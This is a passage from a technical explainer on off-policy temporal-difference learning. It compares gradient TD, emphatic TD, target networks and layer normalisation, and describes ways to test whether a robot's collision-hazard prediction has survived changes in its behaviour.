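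Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The researchers reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second learnable number, u, so that each value was w times the sum of the feature and u. The values first grew as if they would diverge, then shrank to the correct answer of zero. Extra flexibility can therefore turn permanent divergence into a temporary spike, though a robot that acted on its predictions during the spike would still be relying on badly wrong values.

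Runs with impossible value estimates usually scored worse. Some Q-learning runs still played reasonably well with estimates of around 1,000, because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly. But a collision warning compares one prediction with a fixed threshold, so an inflated prediction sets it off everywhere.

A target network delays divergence in the linear examples but doesn't prevent it. In the one-weight corridor with the reflex on, suppose the robot refreshes its copy of the weight every 50 visits. Between refreshes, w levels off near 1.8 times the copied weight. Fifty visits then multiply w by about 1.8, instead of 47 without the target network, but w keeps growing with every refresh.

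The Atari agents were also less off-policy than the corridor robot. They took random actions only 1% of the time and otherwise followed the greedy policy, which was also their target policy. They could correct an overestimated action by trying it, whereas the corridor robot has stopped taking the action that its prediction is about. The absence of unbounded divergence on Atari is therefore weak evidence that a hazard prediction will stay finite.

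### Evidence since the Atari study

Later work supports the view that inflated values are a practical problem, even when they don't grow forever. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) calls unrealistically high action values the most common failure of deep Q-learning and reports that they occur often in practice. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive and explains that bootstrapping from imperfect estimates can sustain it throughout training. Both papers concern agents that learn to maximise reward, where choosing the highest estimate adds its own upward bias. Predictions for a fixed policy don't have that bias, so these findings can't show how much of the inflation comes from the triad alone.

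*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) notes that Q-learning can be unstable even with linear function approximation, and that its behaviour is not yet fully understood. The paper also describes a provably stable variant that uses a target network and limits the size of the estimates.

Learning from a fixed log is closer to the corridor robot's situation, because the learner can't collect new data to correct a value that starts to grow. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a two-state example of learning from a fixed log in which TD diverges even though the features can represent the true values exactly. Kang also cites 2021 experiments that found similar instability with neural networks, even after pre-training.

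## Choosing an off-policy algorithm that stays stable

The one-weight corridor robot's updates diverged even though it had correct importance ratios, a fixed target policy and a trained prediction. An engineer can prevent this divergence by changing the direction of each update, changing how much each state counts, holding the target fixed for a while, or limiting the size of a network's features. Some of these changes stop the divergence but don't produce a useful prediction.

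The calculations below mostly use the robot that usually turns back in the far cell but explores by driving on into the wall on one approach in ten. For this robot, the average update α(b − Aw) has A = −0.4 and b = 0.2, so w grows without limit from any starting value above −0.5.

### Gradient TD

Ordinary TD ignores the effect of each update on its own target, which is why the far cell's error kept growing. Gradient TD methods choose a measure of error and move the weights down its slope. The usual measure is the projected Bellman error,

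PBE(w) = (b − Aw)ᵀM⁻¹(b − Aw)

where M is the average of x(s)x(s)ᵀ over the states the robot visits. The Bellman error is the average gap between the predictions and their targets, and projecting it keeps only the part that the features can express. With one weight, the PBE is (b − Aw)²/M. This is a bowl with its lowest point at w = b/A, whether A is positive or negative, so moving downhill works even where ordinary TD runs away.

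The slope contains a product of averages, which a single observed step can't estimate without bias. Gradient TD therefore learns a second set of weights, h, so that h·x(s) predicts the TD error in state s. In the version called TDC (TD with gradient correction), the updates after each step are

δ = C + γw·x(s′) − w·x(s)

w ← w + αρ[δx(s) − γ(h·x(s))x(s′)]

h ← h + α_hρ[δ − h·x(s)]x(s)

The term δx(s) is the ordinary TD update, and the term after it is the correction. Suppose the robot has trained by driving into the wall, so w = 0.625, and its near-cell reflex has just switched on. In the far cell δ = 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, so ordinary TD would raise w by 0.5α. Once h has learned to predict that error, the correction is 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, and w falls by 0.4α instead.

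TDC is provably stable with linear predictions, but it has two step sizes to tune, α for w and α_h for h. Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2018), in *Online Off-policy Prediction*, explain that in theory α_h should be larger than α so that h can keep up with w. In practice, when the behaviour was close to the target policy, an α much larger than α_h often worked best. This almost switches the correction off. Baird's counterexample, however, needed α_h to be larger than α.

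TDC also settles where TD would if TD were stable, and that point may be a bad prediction. In the corridor it is w = 0.2/(−0.4) = −0.5, which gives −0.5 for the far cell and −1 for the near cell, although a collision count can't be negative. The single feature and the lopsided data together cause this error. With the two features used earlier, which can represent both true values, TDC settles at the correct predictions. If the robot explores on exactly one approach in five, A is zero and the bowl is flat, so on average w stays where it started. *R-GTD* (2026) analyses gradient TD in singular cases like this.

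### Regularised corrections

TDRC (TD with regularised corrections) keeps TDC's update for w and shrinks h a little at every step:

h ← h + α(ρ[δ − h·x(s)]x(s) − βh)

With β = 0 this is TDC. As β grows, h shrinks towards zero and the method approaches ordinary TD. The usual setting is β = 1 with the same step size for both sets of weights, so only α needs tuning.

Ghiassian's doctoral thesis, *Online Off-policy Prediction* (2022), which shares its title with the 2018 paper, compared TDRC with other methods on small prediction problems, using 200 runs for each. TDRC did about as well as ordinary off-policy TD where TD did well, and it stayed stable on Baird's counterexample, where TD diverged. Similar values of β worked on all the problems.

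The usual setting, β = 1, isn't safe for every set of features, though. In the corridor, TDRC is stable only if β is below 0.4, and with β = 1 the weight still diverges, but more slowly than under ordinary TD. Doubling the feature values raises the limit to 1.6, so an engineer who relies on β = 1 should check how large the features are.

### Emphatic TD

Emphatic TD needs no second set of weights. It multiplies each update by a running trace F, which starts every episode at 1. In its simplest form,

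F ← 1 + γρ′F

w ← w + αρFδx(s)

where ρ′ is the importance ratio of the previous action. When the exploring robot drives forward from the far cell the ratio is 10, so on arrival in the near cell F = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The robot gets there on only one approach in ten, so the near cell's total weight per approach is 1, the same as the far cell's. The balance becomes A = −0.8 + 4 = 3.2 and b = 2, and w settles at 0.625, as it did when the robot drove into the wall every time.

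The on-policy stability proof depended on updating each state at least as often as the learner arrives there. Emphatic TD restores a slightly weaker version of this condition. Let f(s) be the total weight that the trace gives state s on average. It is at least γ times the weight arriving from other states under the target policy. Repeating the earlier argument with f in place of the visit frequencies gives

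wᵀAw ≥ (1 − √γ) Σ f(s)y(s)²

where y(s) is the prediction in state s, so the average update is stable unless some features are redundant. According to Ghiassian and colleagues, later proofs show that emphatic TD with linear predictions converges with probability 1, and that its final error can't become arbitrarily bad in the way Kolter's example showed for ordinary TD.

The drawback is high variance, because F multiplies the ratios of successive actions. If each forward drive has a probability of 0.01, F is 91 after one drive and 8,191 after two in a row. The average of F never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), but the average of F² can grow without limit in a long episode. When the target policy always takes one action and the behaviour takes it with probability p at every step, the average of F² grows without limit if γ²/p is at least 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that follows the target policy on four steps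 out of five meets this condition, since γ²/p is about 1.01.

A variant replaces γ in the trace with a smaller number. This lowers the variance but adds bias, and if the number is too small, the updates can become unstable again. Setting it to zero gives ordinary off-policy TD.

### Stable updates still need data

The table compares average updates in the one-weight corridor for two behaviours. In the middle column, the robot explores as described above. In the last column, it always drives forward in the far cell and always turns in the near cell, so coverage fails. The weight penalty subtracts ηw from the update on each approach.

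| Method | w when the robot explores | w when it always turns in the near cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary off-policy TD | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| TDC | −0.5 | 0 |
| TDRC, β = 1 | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| TDRC, β = 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Emphatic TD | 0.625 | grows without limit |
| TD with a weight penalty, η = 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Algorithms designed for off-policy stability cannot make up for missing coverage. When the robot always turns, emphatic TD gives the near cell extra weight, but every update there has a ratio of zero, so w still grows by 8% per visit. TDC brings w down to 0, which erases the warning.

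The position of the ratio ρ also affects whether TDC stays stable. Ghiassian and colleagues use a version that multiplies only δ by ρ in the update for h. With full coverage, the two versions have the same average update. But when the robot always turns in the near cell, their version keeps shrinking h there. This makes the correction too weak, and w grows by about 5% per visit.

Stability also doesn't protect a prediction from interference. In the two-corridor example, one trip through the safe corridor ends the episode. There is no next state, so TDC's correction is zero, and F is 1. Both methods therefore make the same updates as ordinary TD, and V(near) still fades towards 0.5.

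### Target networks and layer normalisation

Deep networks usually rely on other stabilisers. One is the target network, the periodically refreshed copy that supplies the bootstrapped part of the target, C + γV_copy(s′). Target networks are still commonly used. For example, *Terminal Fano 4-fold Hypersurfaces via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a frozen copy while training a network by TD to guide a mathematical search.

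A copy alone only delayed divergence in the corridor, and the linear convergence proof by Zhang, Yao and Whiteson requires a penalty on large weights as well as a copy. This penalty can leave the exploring robot's weight far from its best-fitting value of 0.79. With η = 1 the weight is held at 0.33, and with η = 0.5 it settles at 2, which predicts 4 collisions from the near cell.

Layer normalisation limits the features instead. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. With suitable scaling, the resulting feature vector has a length of at most 1 in every state, so no state can have features twice as large as another's, as the near cell did.

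To see how this helps, take any final-layer weights and let y and y′ be the predictions they give for a state and the next one. The step contributes y² − γyy′ to wᵀAw, which equals

(y − γy′/2)² − (γy′/2)²

Only the last term can make the contribution negative. Since the features have length at most 1, that term is at most (γ/2)² times the squared length of the weights. A penalty on the final layer slightly stronger than (γ/2)², which is 0.2025 for γ = 0.9, therefore keeps the total from going negative under any behaviour policy.

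In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) extended this reasoning to a network with a hidden layer and proved that TD then converges without a target network or replay buffer. Their theorem requires a sufficiently wide normalised layer, bounded weights, smooth activation functions, a shrinking step size and a small penalty on the weights. It doesn't give a usable figure for how wide the layer must be. It also assumes either a fixed data distribution that reaches every state and action, or behaviour that settles into a steady pattern of visits.

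On Baird's counterexample, layer normalisation with a small penalty kept the values stable. Most of the benefit came from the normalisation, and the penalty by itself made relatively little difference. In all the other environments tested, normalisation alone was enough.

Gallici and colleagues then built PQN, a form of Q-learning that uses many parallel copies of the environment. On ten Atari games it scored better than PPO and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. It reached human-level scores on 40 of the 57 games in the full set.

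Earlier results were less favourable. *CrossQ* (2019) reported that, with layer normalisation, two continuous-control methods trained stably without target networks but performed worse on average than with them. The difference matters less for a hazard predictor than for a game player, since none of these experiments measured a fixed prediction about behaviour the agent had abandoned.

### Comparisons in small simulated worlds

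Ghiassian and colleagues tested linear methods in two simulated worlds, repeating every setting 50 times. The Collision problem is an earlier version of the eight-state collision task already described. In this version, retreating returns the vehicle to one of the first four states instead of ending the episode. In Four Rooms, the learner wanders at random through a grid and learns eight predictions at once, each about following the shortest path to a particular doorway. The features in both worlds were deliberately too coarse to represent the true values.

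With one-step bootstrapping (λ = 0), emphatic TD's final error on the Collision problem was close to 0.1, compared with about 0.3 for both the standard gradient method and ordinary off-policy TD. This result is more convincing because the error measure weighted states by how often the behaviour policy visited them, as the gradient method does but emphatic TD doesn't. In Four Rooms, emphatic TD again finished with the lowest error but learned more slowly. Ordinary TD learned quickly but finished with the highest error.

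Most of these differences disappeared at λ = 0.9. Long traces make the updates rely less on bootstrapping, and at λ = 1 the gradient correction vanishes, so gradient TD and ordinary TD become the same algorithm.

The researchers then changed the behaviour policy in four states of the grid to take one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1%. Ratios now reached 50. At λ = 0, the gradient and emphatic methods learned much more slowly than the methods that limit products of ratios, but ended with lower errors. At λ = 0.9, their learning curves became erratic and their results got worse. The ratio-limiting methods stayed reliable but gained little accuracy from the longer traces.

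Ghiassian and Sutton later examined the Collision task in more detail, testing about 20,000 combinations of algorithm and settings. An episode reaches the last state only one time in eight and ends in a collision one time in sixteen. At λ = 0, the two emphatic methods had an average error of about 0.15, compared with about 0.32 for nearly all the others. Emphatic TD's best step size also changed little with λ, which makes it easier to tune.

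Ordinary off-policy TD was good enough here with long traces. At λ = 1 it matched the best error of any method, about 0.1, across at least an eightfold range of step sizes. TDRC was the easiest gradient method to use. Proximal GTD2, another gradient method, reached a lower error at λ = 0 but was more sensitive to its step size, and under some settings its error fell and then rose again.

### Comparisons on robots

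Simulated corridors have exact states and short episodes. *Prediction in Intelligence* (Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues, 2019) reports three comparisons on physical robots. Two of the comparisons used the Kobuki, a wheeled robot.

In the simplest task, the learner predicted how soon a motor swinging back and forth would reach a certain angle. The behaviour policy moved the motor in the target policy's direction 90% of the time. Over 30 runs of 20,000 steps, the emphatic methods learned faster than the others at λ = 0 and reached clearly lower errors, and they did so over a wide range of step sizes.

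The second task was collision prediction. A Kobuki robot wandered around a pen, driving forward 90% of the time and otherwise turning left. It learned to predict from 50 camera pixels how soon it would bump into something if it kept driving forward. Collecting the 30 runs took about 60 hours. At λ = 0 all the methods had similar final errors, though the standard gradient method learned slightly faster and was slightly more accurate. Emphatic TD needed much smaller step sizes. Ordinary TD worked across one of the widest ranges of step sizes, but its error was somewhat higher.

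Rafiee and colleagues conclude that emphatic methods do better when the behaviour is close to the target policy, and gradient methods when it is more random. But both behaviours followed the target policy 90% of the time (p = 0.9). The Kobuki's prediction looked further ahead, with γ = 0.97 instead of the motor's 0.9. The ratio γ²/p is therefore about 1.05 for the Kobuki and 0.9 for the motor, so only the Kobuki's emphatic trace could have unlimited variance if no bump reset it. This may partly explain the different results, although the two tasks also had very different sensors.

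In the last task, a Kobuki learned to turn towards its charging station in the shorter direction. Q-learning, Greedy-GQ (a gradient method) and a method without importance ratios all learned this within 20,000 steps. Greedy-GQ learned fastest on average and varied least between runs. This is weaker evidence than the prediction results because there were only four runs and the researchers chose one setting per method by inspecting plots of the learned values.

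All these behaviours kept supplying relevant data. The Kobuki in the pen, for example, kept driving at walls throughout. The comparisons can therefore guide the choice of algorithm for a robot that explores, but they don't test a robot that has stopped hitting things.

### Gradient methods in deep networks

Until recently, hardly anyone used gradient TD with deep networks. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, 2025) replaced the weights h with a second network that predicts the TD error. They also extended the method to errors over many steps, as TD(λ) does. One version learns from stored sequences, and a streaming version uses each step once, as it arrives. The streaming version keeps eligibility traces, which are fading records of how recent predictions depended on the weights, so that a new error can also correct earlier predictions.

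The stored-data version, Gradient PPO, changes only the part of PPO that learns values. Over 30 runs on each of four simulated robots, it clearly beat PPO on two and roughly matched it on the other two. Gradient PPO ran with tuned settings and PPO with the standard ones, which may account for some of the gain. The streaming version, QRC(λ), beat both ordinary Q(λ) and a recent streaming method on all five simplified Atari games. Removing the regularisation worsened the results, especially in Gradient PPO.

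These experiments measured reward. Gradient PPO learned from sequences generated by its current policy, so it did not need importance ratios, which Elelimy and colleagues warn could add significant variance. They also did not have a proof that the multi-step forms of TDC and TDRC converge with neural networks. The version that follows the exact gradient should converge to a local optimum, but it performed worse.

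*Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) narrows the theoretical gap by analyzing TDC's convergence when a neural network predicts the value of a fixed policy. The analysis assumes that the network's weights stay within set bounds.

A practical difficulty has been that modern optimisers change the step size constantly. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that the step size belongs inside the trace:

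z ← γλz + α∇V(s)

w ← w + δz

Suppose λ = 1, γ = 0.9, and the step size is 0.1 in the far cell and 0.01 in the near cell. A bump with error δ should then change the far cell's table entry by 0.1 × 0.9 × δ = 0.09δ. Multiplying the whole trace by the latest step size, 0.01, gives only 0.009δ. The step sizes of Adam, the most common optimiser, can't simply be included in the trace, because they depend on errors that haven't been computed yet.

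Their new optimiser avoids this by limiting how far each update moves the network's outputs. With it, the streaming methods beat earlier ones on all the simplified Atari games and matched them on simulated robots. They also matched or beat PPO in most environments, without storing data as PPO does. Streaming gradient methods are therefore competitive for learning to act, but nobody has yet shown that they preserve a fixed hazard prediction under large ratios.

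### Matching the method to the problem

For a collision warning with linear features and modest importance-sampling ratios, ordinary off-policy TD with long traces is a reasonable start, provided the engineer watches for predictions outside their possible range. If these appear, TDRC is the natural next choice. Emphatic TD suits behaviour close to the target policy, where its trace stays small. Layer normalisation adds little computation to a deep network, so it is reasonable to include it from the start.

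| Method | Stability guarantee | Extra cost | Variance | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy TD(λ) | None in general | None | Grows with products of ratios when λ is high | Modest ratios and long traces |
| TDC | Linear predictions, with coverage and suitable step sizes | Second set of weights and second step size | Similar to off-policy TD | Behaviour far from the target policy |
| TDRC | As TDC, if β is small enough for the features | Second set of weights | Similar to off-policy TD | First gradient method to try |
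| Emphatic TD | Linear predictions, with coverage | One running number | Can be very high, even at λ = 0 | Behaviour close to the target policy, or short episodes |
| Target network | Linear predictions with a weight penalty | Copy of the network and slower learning | Ratios still add variance | Deep networks trained by replay |
| Layer normalisation | Wide networks with bounded weights and a small penalty | Little computation | Ratios still add variance | Deep networks generally |
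| Gradient eligibility traces | Not yet proved for the best-performing deep versions | Second network | High if ratios multiply | Deep networks that learn from a stream |

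## Testing whether a prediction has survived

A learner's training error is a poor guide to whether an old prediction has survived, because the learner computes it only in the states it now visits. The two-corridor robot, for example, began with V(near) = 1, which was correct, and V(safe) = 0.5, which was too high, and then drove only through the safe corridor.

| Safe trip | Size of the TD error | V(near) afterwards | Error in V(near) |
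|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.563 | 0.438 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

An engineer watching the training error would see it halve on every trip, while the same updates ruined the collision warning.

The error can also be zero in a state whose prediction is wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, compare the Bellman error, which is the average TD error in a state, with the value error, the gap between a prediction and its true value. Apart from its sign, the Bellman error equals

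value error here − γ × average value error in the next state

so errors in the same direction cancel. In the earlier example where the reflex cut training short, the robot was left with V(near) = 0.522 and V(far) = 0.47. These are too low by 0.478 and 0.43, and 0.43 − 0.9 × 0.478 = 0. The robot drives out of the far cell on every approach and never sees an error there.

Missing data make the Bellman error a worse measure of how accurate predictions are, but it can be a poor measure even when no data are missing. With γ = 0.99, predictions that are all too high by 1 have a Bellman error of only 0.01. If each is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the predictions are just as inaccurate, but the average size of the Bellman error is 1. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained value functions on a million steps of on-policy data. The method that directly minimised the Bellman error made it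 lowest, but its values were less accurate than those of a method that repeatedly fitted fixed targets.

### Probe states

The easiest check is to save some probe states before the behaviour changes and recompute their predictions regularly afterwards. A probe state is a stored input, such as the camera image from the near cell, together with the return the robot got from there under the target policy. The learner never trains on probe states, and the robot doesn't have to drive to check them.

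The engineer should store raw sensor readings, because the layers that turn them into features may change too. Comparing predictions is also better than comparing weights, because different weights can give the same prediction. In the two-corridor example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) both give V(near) = 1. Sanati and colleagues likewise define forgetting by changes in a learner's predictions, and exclude internal changes that never affect its behaviour.

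Probe states should be separate from any states the learner replays or protects with a penalty, because predictions for those states may stay the same while predictions for similar states weaken. Some probe states should also be safe ones, to reveal whether the prediction has increased across all states.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, use stored steps to measure the damage from each update. They calculate

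(TD error after the update)² − (TD error before it)²

and average it over a sample of past steps. A positive average means that the update did more harm than good. To summarise a whole run, they average the worst tenth of its training phases, since a few bad phases can destabilise learning without much effect on the overall mean. Across different networks, higher interference went with less stable performance.

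For a stored bump in the near cell, the first safe trip raises the squared error from 0 to 0.0625, so the measure detects the damage. But Liu and colleagues sample from the agent's buffer, which may no longer contain any bumps. A stored step from the far cell can also mislead, because its target is 0.9 × V(near). If V(near) falls to 0.563 and V(far) to 0.506, the error on that step is zero. A stored return of 0.9 from the far cell would still show the drop. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) accordingly defines interference for a fixed target policy as a rise in the squared value error.

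This comparison works only if the target policy stays fixed. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) describes how a PPO critic can fit a batch of experience well and later have a high error on the same batch. The critic is supposed to evaluate the current policy, which has changed since then, so the higher error alone doesn't show that the critic forgot anything.

Engineers can also construct probes by changing one detail of a real state. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines a frozen network whose predicted value falls almost to zero as a game progresses. The paper proposes that the network treats the agent's inventory as a record of rewards already collected, and tests this by adding items to the inventory while leaving everything else unchanged. It also checks whether a set of altered states has values in the order an expert would expect. For a collision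 predictor, an engineer could edit the distance to the wall in a stored image and check that the prediction rises as the wall gets closer. However, the values can stay in the right order even when the prediction is too low to trigger the reflex. After three safe trips, V(near) is still well above V(safe), but it is below the reflex's threshold of 0.6.

A probe can detect a change in the prediction but not in the world. If somebody removes the wall, the stored return of 1 is out of date, but a prediction that stays at 1 will still pass the test.

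### Comparing predictions with real returns

To find out whether a prediction is still accurate, the robot has to record it, follow the target policy, add up the discounted cumulants and compare the total with the prediction.

White and colleagues did this for the 795 off-policy predictions that their robot learned about five target policies. About every five seconds, on average, the robot interrupted its random behaviour, paused learning and followed one of these policies for five seconds to test all the predictions about it. It then spent two seconds returning to the centre of its pen. The run lasted 7.3 hours, and about half of the data came from tests.

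Each prediction's score was its squared error divided by the variance of its returns, so a score of 1 is no better than always predicting the average return. The mean score finished below 1, and no prediction diverged, although some had in earlier runs with larger step sizes. *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge* (White, 2015), a doctoral thesis, reports a similar experiment lasting 6.7 hours, in which the median prediction explained about 40% of the variance in its returns. Predictions about external sensors such as light and distance did better than those about the robot's own motors and movement.

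Testing takes longer when there are more policies or when the predictions look further ahead. Testing 1,000 policies 100 times each for five seconds would take 139 hours of driving. White estimates that a prediction covering eight seconds needs a test of at least 90 seconds. Testing predictions about hazards can also cause the harm they predict.

One bump is enough to confirm that a solid wall is still there. Testing a prediction about a door that is closed half the time takes more trials, because each trial returns 0 or 1 and the average of n trials has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Distinguishing a true value of 0.5 from a prediction of 0.4 with reasonable confidence takes about 100 trials, around 50 of which end in a bump.

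Test results also depend on where the trials start. White warns that if tests often start near a wall but most of the training data come from open floor, the robot may appear to have learned nothing. An engineer testing a hazard prediction should therefore start some trials in the places where the robot will rely on the warning.

### Estimating the error during learning

To avoid the driving, White and colleagues use the ordinary data stream to estimate the projected Bellman error, which gradient TD methods minimise. White's version is called RUPEE, the recent unsigned projected error estimate. With one-step updates it is

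RUPEE = √|h·d|

where d is a running average of ρδx(s), the correction that TD would make to the weights, and h is gradient TD's second set of weights, which predicts the TD error. If recent errors still push the weights in a consistent direction, d and h are large. When the pushes cancel, both approach zero. Each update needs only a few calculations per weight, and the robot never has to stop learning.

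White and colleagues tested the estimates on a simulated chain of seven states, where they could calculate the exact error, and the estimates followed it closely. They then ran the physical robot for six hours and reset the weights of 265 predictions to zero partway through. The trial errors and the online estimates both jumped, but the estimates took longer to recover because h still held values from before the reset. Because the online estimates didn't require trials, the robot could learn about 1,000 randomly generated policies. White later tracked 2,500 predictions about 300 policies within the robot's time step of a tenth of a second.

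These tests damaged every prediction at once, while the robot kept moving at random and collecting relevant data. A robot that avoids a wall doesn't collect such data. White points out that the projected error doesn't account for states the behaviour never visits, or for value functions the features can't represent, so it can be zero even when predictions are far from the true values.

The corridor shows both limits. In the two-corridor example, RUPEE equals V(safe) when its averages are up to date, so it falls from 0.5 to zero while V(near) falls from 1 to 0.5. In the one-weight corridor, RUPEE reaches zero after on-policy training at w = 0.625, where the predictions are 0.625 and 1.25 instead of 0.9 and 1. RUPEE does detect divergence. When the reflex comes on, w and RUPEE both grow by 8% per visit.

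White also describes a measure that reacts faster, unexpected demon error, which divides a running average of the TD error by the error's usual standard deviation. A small wheeled robot learned to predict how long it would take to bump into something if it drove forward and how much current it would draw if it rotated. It then followed the target policy of whichever prediction had the larger unexpected demon error. When the experimenters loaded it with a five-pound weight, the prediction of current became wrong, and the robot kept rotating until that prediction was accurate again.

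This way, an alarm automatically starts a trial of the target policy. But only a surprising observation triggers the alarm, and a robot that always turns away from where a wall used to be observes nothing surprising. The wheeled robot avoided this problem by choosing between the two policies at random when neither error was high.

### Separating the causes

Once a probe or trial shows a problem, the engineer can compare the logs with the signs below, then change one thing to confirm the cause.

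| Cause | Visit counts | Importance ratios | Probe predictions | Weight size | Confirming intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed target policy | Visits continue, but with different actions | 1, because the target changes with the behaviour | Move towards the new behaviour's returns | Stays bounded | Hold the behaviour fixed: predictions settle at its returns |
| Lost coverage | Few or no target actions in the probe state | 0 on nearly every visit there | Stay still, even if the world changes | Steady | Add a little exploration: new outcomes correct any error |
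| Interference | Many visits to states that share weights with the probe | Above 0 in those states, 0 in the probe state | Drift towards values that suit the other states | Changes but stays bounded | Give the probe state its own weights: the drift stops |
| Divergence | Many updates in one state, few in the state after it | Above 0 in the first state, mostly 0 in the next | Grow, often beyond any possible value | Keeps growing | Remove bootstrapping: the growth stops |

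Weight size is worth logging even for an algorithm designed to be stable. On a version of Baird's counterexample, White found that gradient TD with λ = 0.9 diverged at every step size tested, including extremely small ones.

The order of the interventions matters because some of them stop more than one problem. Separate weights, for example, stop both interference and divergence. A few forward drives can repair a prediction no matter what damaged it, so recovery after exploration doesn't identify the cause. Removing bootstrapping is more specific, because interference can continue without bootstrapping.

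These comparisons are best run on copies of the learner that start from the same saved weights and receive the same log in the same order, so that no copy can alter its own data. Ostrovski and colleagues used copies that were restricted in this way in their tandem experiments. When they froze the replay buffer instead of the policy that filled it, the copied network's performance still collapsed, though more slowly.

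Liu and colleagues illustrate the test with separate weights in a simulation of two unconnected rooms. The best route in one room is the reverse of the best route in the other, and the agent's input includes the room number. A DQN trained in the first room lost its ability there after the experimenters moved it to the second. A linear learner whose features for the two rooms didn't overlap kept its performance in the first room.

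A change in visit counts does not prove that the change caused the forgetting. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) replaced approximate parts of Q-learning with exact ones to separate the sources of error. Neither larger shifts in the data nor faster-moving targets were associated with worse performance, and some sampling methods with large shifts performed very well.

### One diagnosis in the corridor

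Suppose the engineer checks the two-corridor robot after three safe trips. The training error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125, but the probe for the near cell has also dropped, from 1 to 0.563. The target policy is still to drive forward. The log contains four approaches to the wall, all ending in turns with a ratio of 0, and three safe trips with a ratio of 1.

The engineer pauses learning and has the robot drive slowly into the wall once. The return is 1, so the wall is still there and the prediction is wrong. Turning in the near cell returns 0, so the prediction doesn't match the current behaviour either. This rules out a changed target policy. Lost coverage alone would have left the prediction at 1. The length of the weight vector has fallen from 0.71 to 0.50, so divergence is unlikely.

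The engineer then replays the log to two copies with the original weights. The copy without bootstrapping also ends at 0.563, because a safe trip ends the episode and its target contains no prediction. In the other copy, the near cell has its own weight, which starts at 1. The near cell's prediction stays at 1 while V(safe) falls to 0.063, so the cause is interference.

If learning had stayed on during the test drive, the bump would have restored V(near) to 1 and made the problem look solved. The next safe trip would have lowered V(near) to 0.86.

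### When the more accurate prediction is less useful

Even a correct measurement of error may not show whether a prediction is useful for control. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2023) compare a predictor that anticipates an event imperfectly with one that simply repeats the last signal it received. The repeating predictor can have lower error, although it reports a collision only after the collision has happened.

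In a constructed example, a robot repeatedly leans against a wall for 50 steps and then drives freely for 50 steps. At each step, it has to predict whether there will be contact on the next one. One predictor repeats the current contact reading. It is wrong only when contact starts or stops, which happens twice every 100 steps, so its average squared error is 2/100 = 0.02. A second predictor gives 0.8 before every step with contact and 0.2 before every step without it, so its average squared error is 0.04. If a prediction above 0.5 counts as a warning, the second predictor warns of every collision one step ahead, while the first never does despite its lower error.

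Kearney and colleagues found the same problem in a Minecraft pen. The agent learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One version used features built from 100 randomly chosen pixels and the sense of touch. The other had a single feature that was always 1, so it couldn't distinguish one place from another, and its prediction only rose and fell after each touch. Over 30 trials of 250,000 steps, the second version accumulated less error as measured by RUPEE.

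The agent then used each touch prediction as the cumulant for two further predictions of whether it could touch something after turning left and after turning right. The accumulated errors of these new predictions differed only slightly between the two versions, but the predictions were very different. When the agent approached a wall and turned left, the predictions built on the single feature indicated a wall on the right too early, and also indicated one on the left as the agent turned away from it. The versions built on pixels matched the true layout much better.

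Kearney and colleagues propose distinguishing such predictions automatically by examining how the learner uses its features. Their method gives each weight w its own step size α, which shrinks as the weight becomes reliable, and calculates |w|/α. A high value means that the feature strongly affects the prediction and its weight no longer needs much correction. This ratio separated the useful touch prediction from the useless one, which the step sizes alone did not.

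The score would not reveal a stale hazard prediction, because a weight that receives no updates keeps both its magnitude and its small step size. An engineer can test usefulness more directly by counting how many warnings come early enough for the robot to turn and how many are false alarms. In the one-weight corridor after on-policy training, the predictions of 0.625 for the far cell and 1.25 for the near cell are both wrong, but a reflex with a threshold of 1 would still let the robot use the far cell and turn it away from the wall in the near one.
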